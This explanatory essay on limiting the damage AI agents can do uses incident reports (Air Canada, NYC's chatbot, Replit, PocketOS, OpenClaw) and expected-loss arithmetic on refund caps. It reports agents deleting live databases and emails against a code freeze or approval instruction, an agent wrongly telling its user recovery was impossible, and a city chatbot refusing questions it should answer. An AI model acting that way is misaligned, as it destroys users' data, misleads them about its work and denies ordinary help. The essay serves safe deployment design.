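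Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot wrote, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to be accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal did not treat the chatbot's reply as a contract, though the damages equaled the discount.

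The Air Canada case is poor evidence about language models. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of that month. A scripted chatbot with a wrong script would have given the same answer. There is also no sign that the inputs had changed, since passengers often ask airlines about special fares.

Whatever kind of chatbot the airline used, ordinary software could have copied the rule on late applications from the policy page into the reply. The two could not then have disagreed, though both would have been wrong if the page was. The airline could also have decided in advance to honour small mistakes. An employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the dispute went on for another year. Paying the fare difference then would have moved the loss from the passenger to the company, though it would not have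 undone the error, because Moffatt would not have taken the flights at full fare.

### Legal advice from a city chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used information from more than 2,000 web pages to answer business owners' questions about city rules. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told reporters that employers could take workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal.

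The city added a warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning was text on a web page and did not restrict what the chatbot could write.

Business owners would be expected to ask about tips and cash payments, so changed inputs don't explain the wrong advice. But the chatbot was sensitive to wording. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot gave a detailed answer about summer programmes for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

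A narrow scope, enforced by software outside the model, would have prevented much of the bad advice. The software could sort questions by topic and, for topics such as wages and housing, show only text that the city's lawyers had approved. But a narrow scope can also block questions the chatbot should answer, as happened when the city restricted its chatbot. In one weekly report, city staff reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about how to apply for childcare. The chatbot also refused a question about business waste, saying it covered only city government topics, then answered the same question in detail on a second try.

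The city's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors counted every question asked and calculated an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had removed the chatbot by 4 February 2026 and sent visitors to its ordinary website.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

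The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them affected the agent's access to the data. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but it was wrong and he recovered the data. Users therefore need a way to find and use the undo function without asking the agent.

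Without permission to write to the live database, the agent could not have deleted it, whatever prompted the deletion. Changed inputs may have played a part, because the deletion reportedly followed database queries that unexpectedly returned nothing. But that explanation comes at least partly from the agent, which was also wrong about whether the database could be recovered.

Replit has since separated the two databases. Its agent can't modify the live one directly and usually reads it through a read-only copy. However, publishing an app also applies any structural changes the agent made in the development database to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading could still lose data. A deleted database can be recovered for seven days, and anyone restoring a backup has to type "restore" first.

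A mistake can't be undone if it also destroys the backup. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent had access to a credential with broad permissions, the cloud provider Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

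### An instruction lost in a large inbox

Changed inputs are a much better explanation for what happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her computer, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval before deleting any. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. In February 2026, the agent started deleting emails from her real inbox without asking, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

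Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), said the real inbox was so big that the software had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's limit, a step called compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. Her later messages, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", had no effect. She wasn't certain of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had deleted the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

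The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so this fault could not appear during the weeks of successful use there. Read-only access would have prevented the damage without making the agent less useful for this task, since Yue had asked only for suggestions. The mail system would have enforced that limit no matter how much of the conversation the software discarded. She also needed a stop button that shut the program down directly, because the agent could ignore a message telling it to stop.

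### What a refund cap does

Suppose the phone company now wants the billing assistant to issue refunds. The expected loss is

Σ (frequency of each kind of error × loss from one such error),

so the company can reduce it by making errors either rarer or less costly.

In an invented month, the assistant handles 1,000 refunds and gets 2% of them wrong. Fifteen of the errors cost £20 each, four cost £100 each, and one, a misplaced decimal point, costs £2,000. The total is

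15 × £20 + 4 × £100 + 1 × £2,000 = £2,700.

The company then has the payment system block any refund above £50 until an employee approves it. This affects 120 refunds, including the five expensive errors. If a review costs £3 and catches 70% of errors, as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Rule | Expected loss from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £2,700 | £0 | £2,700 |
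| Staff approve refunds above £50 | £1,020 | £360 | £1,380 |
| Staff approve every refund | £810 | £3,000 | £3,810 |

The cap cuts the loss from errors by 62% without making the assistant more accurate. To get the same reduction from accuracy alone, the assistant's failure rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.76%. Reviewing every refund costs more than the errors it prevents.

A cap on each refund does little against a small error that keeps recurring. If an outdated policy document leads the assistant to give £40 to 5,000 customers who aren't entitled to it, the company loses £200,000 even though no refund reaches the cap. A second cap of £2,000 on each day's total would stop these payments after 50 refunds a day, and would limit the daily loss even if the company had badly misjudged the failure rate. This makes caps especially useful for a new service, whose failure rate nobody knows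 yet.

Neither cap helps a customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refuses. Expected loss is also a poor guide to disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing customer records worth £50 million adds only £50 to the expected loss, but the company might not survive it. It makes more sense to deny the assistant permission to delete records.

### Limits for the billing assistant

The table shows how the company could apply these limits to each task.

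| Task | Limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A fixed list of topics; others go to staff | Some ordinary questions go unanswered |
| Quoting a deadline | Software inserts the sentence from the current policy | The reply fits unusual cases less well |
| Looking up a charge | Read-only access to that customer's account | The assistant can't correct an obvious mistake |
| Issuing a refund | Caps of £50 per refund and £2,000 per day | Larger refunds take longer |
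| Cancelling a contract | The customer confirms, then has seven days to reverse it | An extra step and a delay |
| Handling a failure or a stuck customer | A button for a call back and a page with the itemised bill | The company still has to pay for staff |

The payment system should enforce refund caps, because the model may misread or lose an instruction in its prompt such as "never refund more than £50". The payment system only has to compare two numbers, and it does so the same way for every customer.

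The confirmation screen for a cancellation should show the contract, end date and fee from the command the software is about to carry out. If the assistant wrote the text, it could describe one contract and cancel another. The company should ask for confirmation only before steps that are hard to reverse, since customers who see a confirmation for every small action will probably stop reading them.

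Undo works only if someone notices the damage in time. The customer will soon notice if her phone stops working, but she may not notice a missing discount within seven days.

The callback button should work without the model, which may have misunderstood the customer. From 1 January 2027, California will similarly require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

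### How companies divide the work

Many companies leave the final decision to people. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for power-grid planning, while engineers review the results and decide. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but its staff are responsible for the final analysis. At L'Oréal, an adviser types a prompt to issue a discount code (PYMNTS, *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*, 2026).

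These accounts are better evidence of how companies divide the work than of how well that division works. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The Duke Energy example comes from an Amazon press release and the DBS example from Google's cloud business. L'Oréal's 64% figure measures time saved, not how many errors reached customers.

The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive cases, such as fraud and safety, to people but does not script every step its AI agents take. Nick Ung of Lyft told Lorica that overly scripted workflows stop agents from handling situations their developers did not foresee. Handling unexpected requests is the main reason to use a language model instead of a menu for a billing assistant. A company can let the assistant investigate an unusual bill in any order and still cap the refund.

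Some tasks have no safe default, so restricting an agent to cautious actions replaces one kind of loss with another. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman about security agents that investigate alerts and decide which to pass on to people. Such an agent can turn away legitimate customers by blocking too much or let an attacker in by blocking too little.

### Autonomy and required reliability

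Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more a system does without a person's approval, the more reliable it needs to be. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion before it has any effect, which helps explain why such assistants became widely used before they were very reliable. When a customer-service agent works alone, its mistakes reach the customer directly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without approval.

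The expected-loss formula gives a rough version of this rule. If the company accepts a loss of £500 per 1,000 actions, an error costs L, and a reviewer catches a share d of errors, the highest acceptable failure rate is

p = 500 / (1,000 × L × (1 − d)).

| | An error costs £50 | An error costs £10 |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Reviewer catches 70% of errors | 3.3% | 16.7% |

An agent that fails 10% of the time is acceptable only if there is a reviewer and each error costs £10 rather than £50. The table supports the argument by Rabanser and colleagues, but it also shows that autonomy is not the only factor. In this example, reducing the cost of an error from £50 to £10 raises the acceptable failure rate more than adding a reviewer does. If the errors are plausible and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the acceptable rate at £50 per error is 1.4%, barely higher than with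 no reviewer.

SaaStr recommends giving agents few permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. Yue's experience shows how this can go wrong if the agents were tested under easier conditions. Before the phone company raises its refund cap from £50 to £200, it should have staff check the assistant's proposed refunds between those amounts. A perfect record on £20 refunds would be weak evidence about larger ones, which tend to involve harder disputes.
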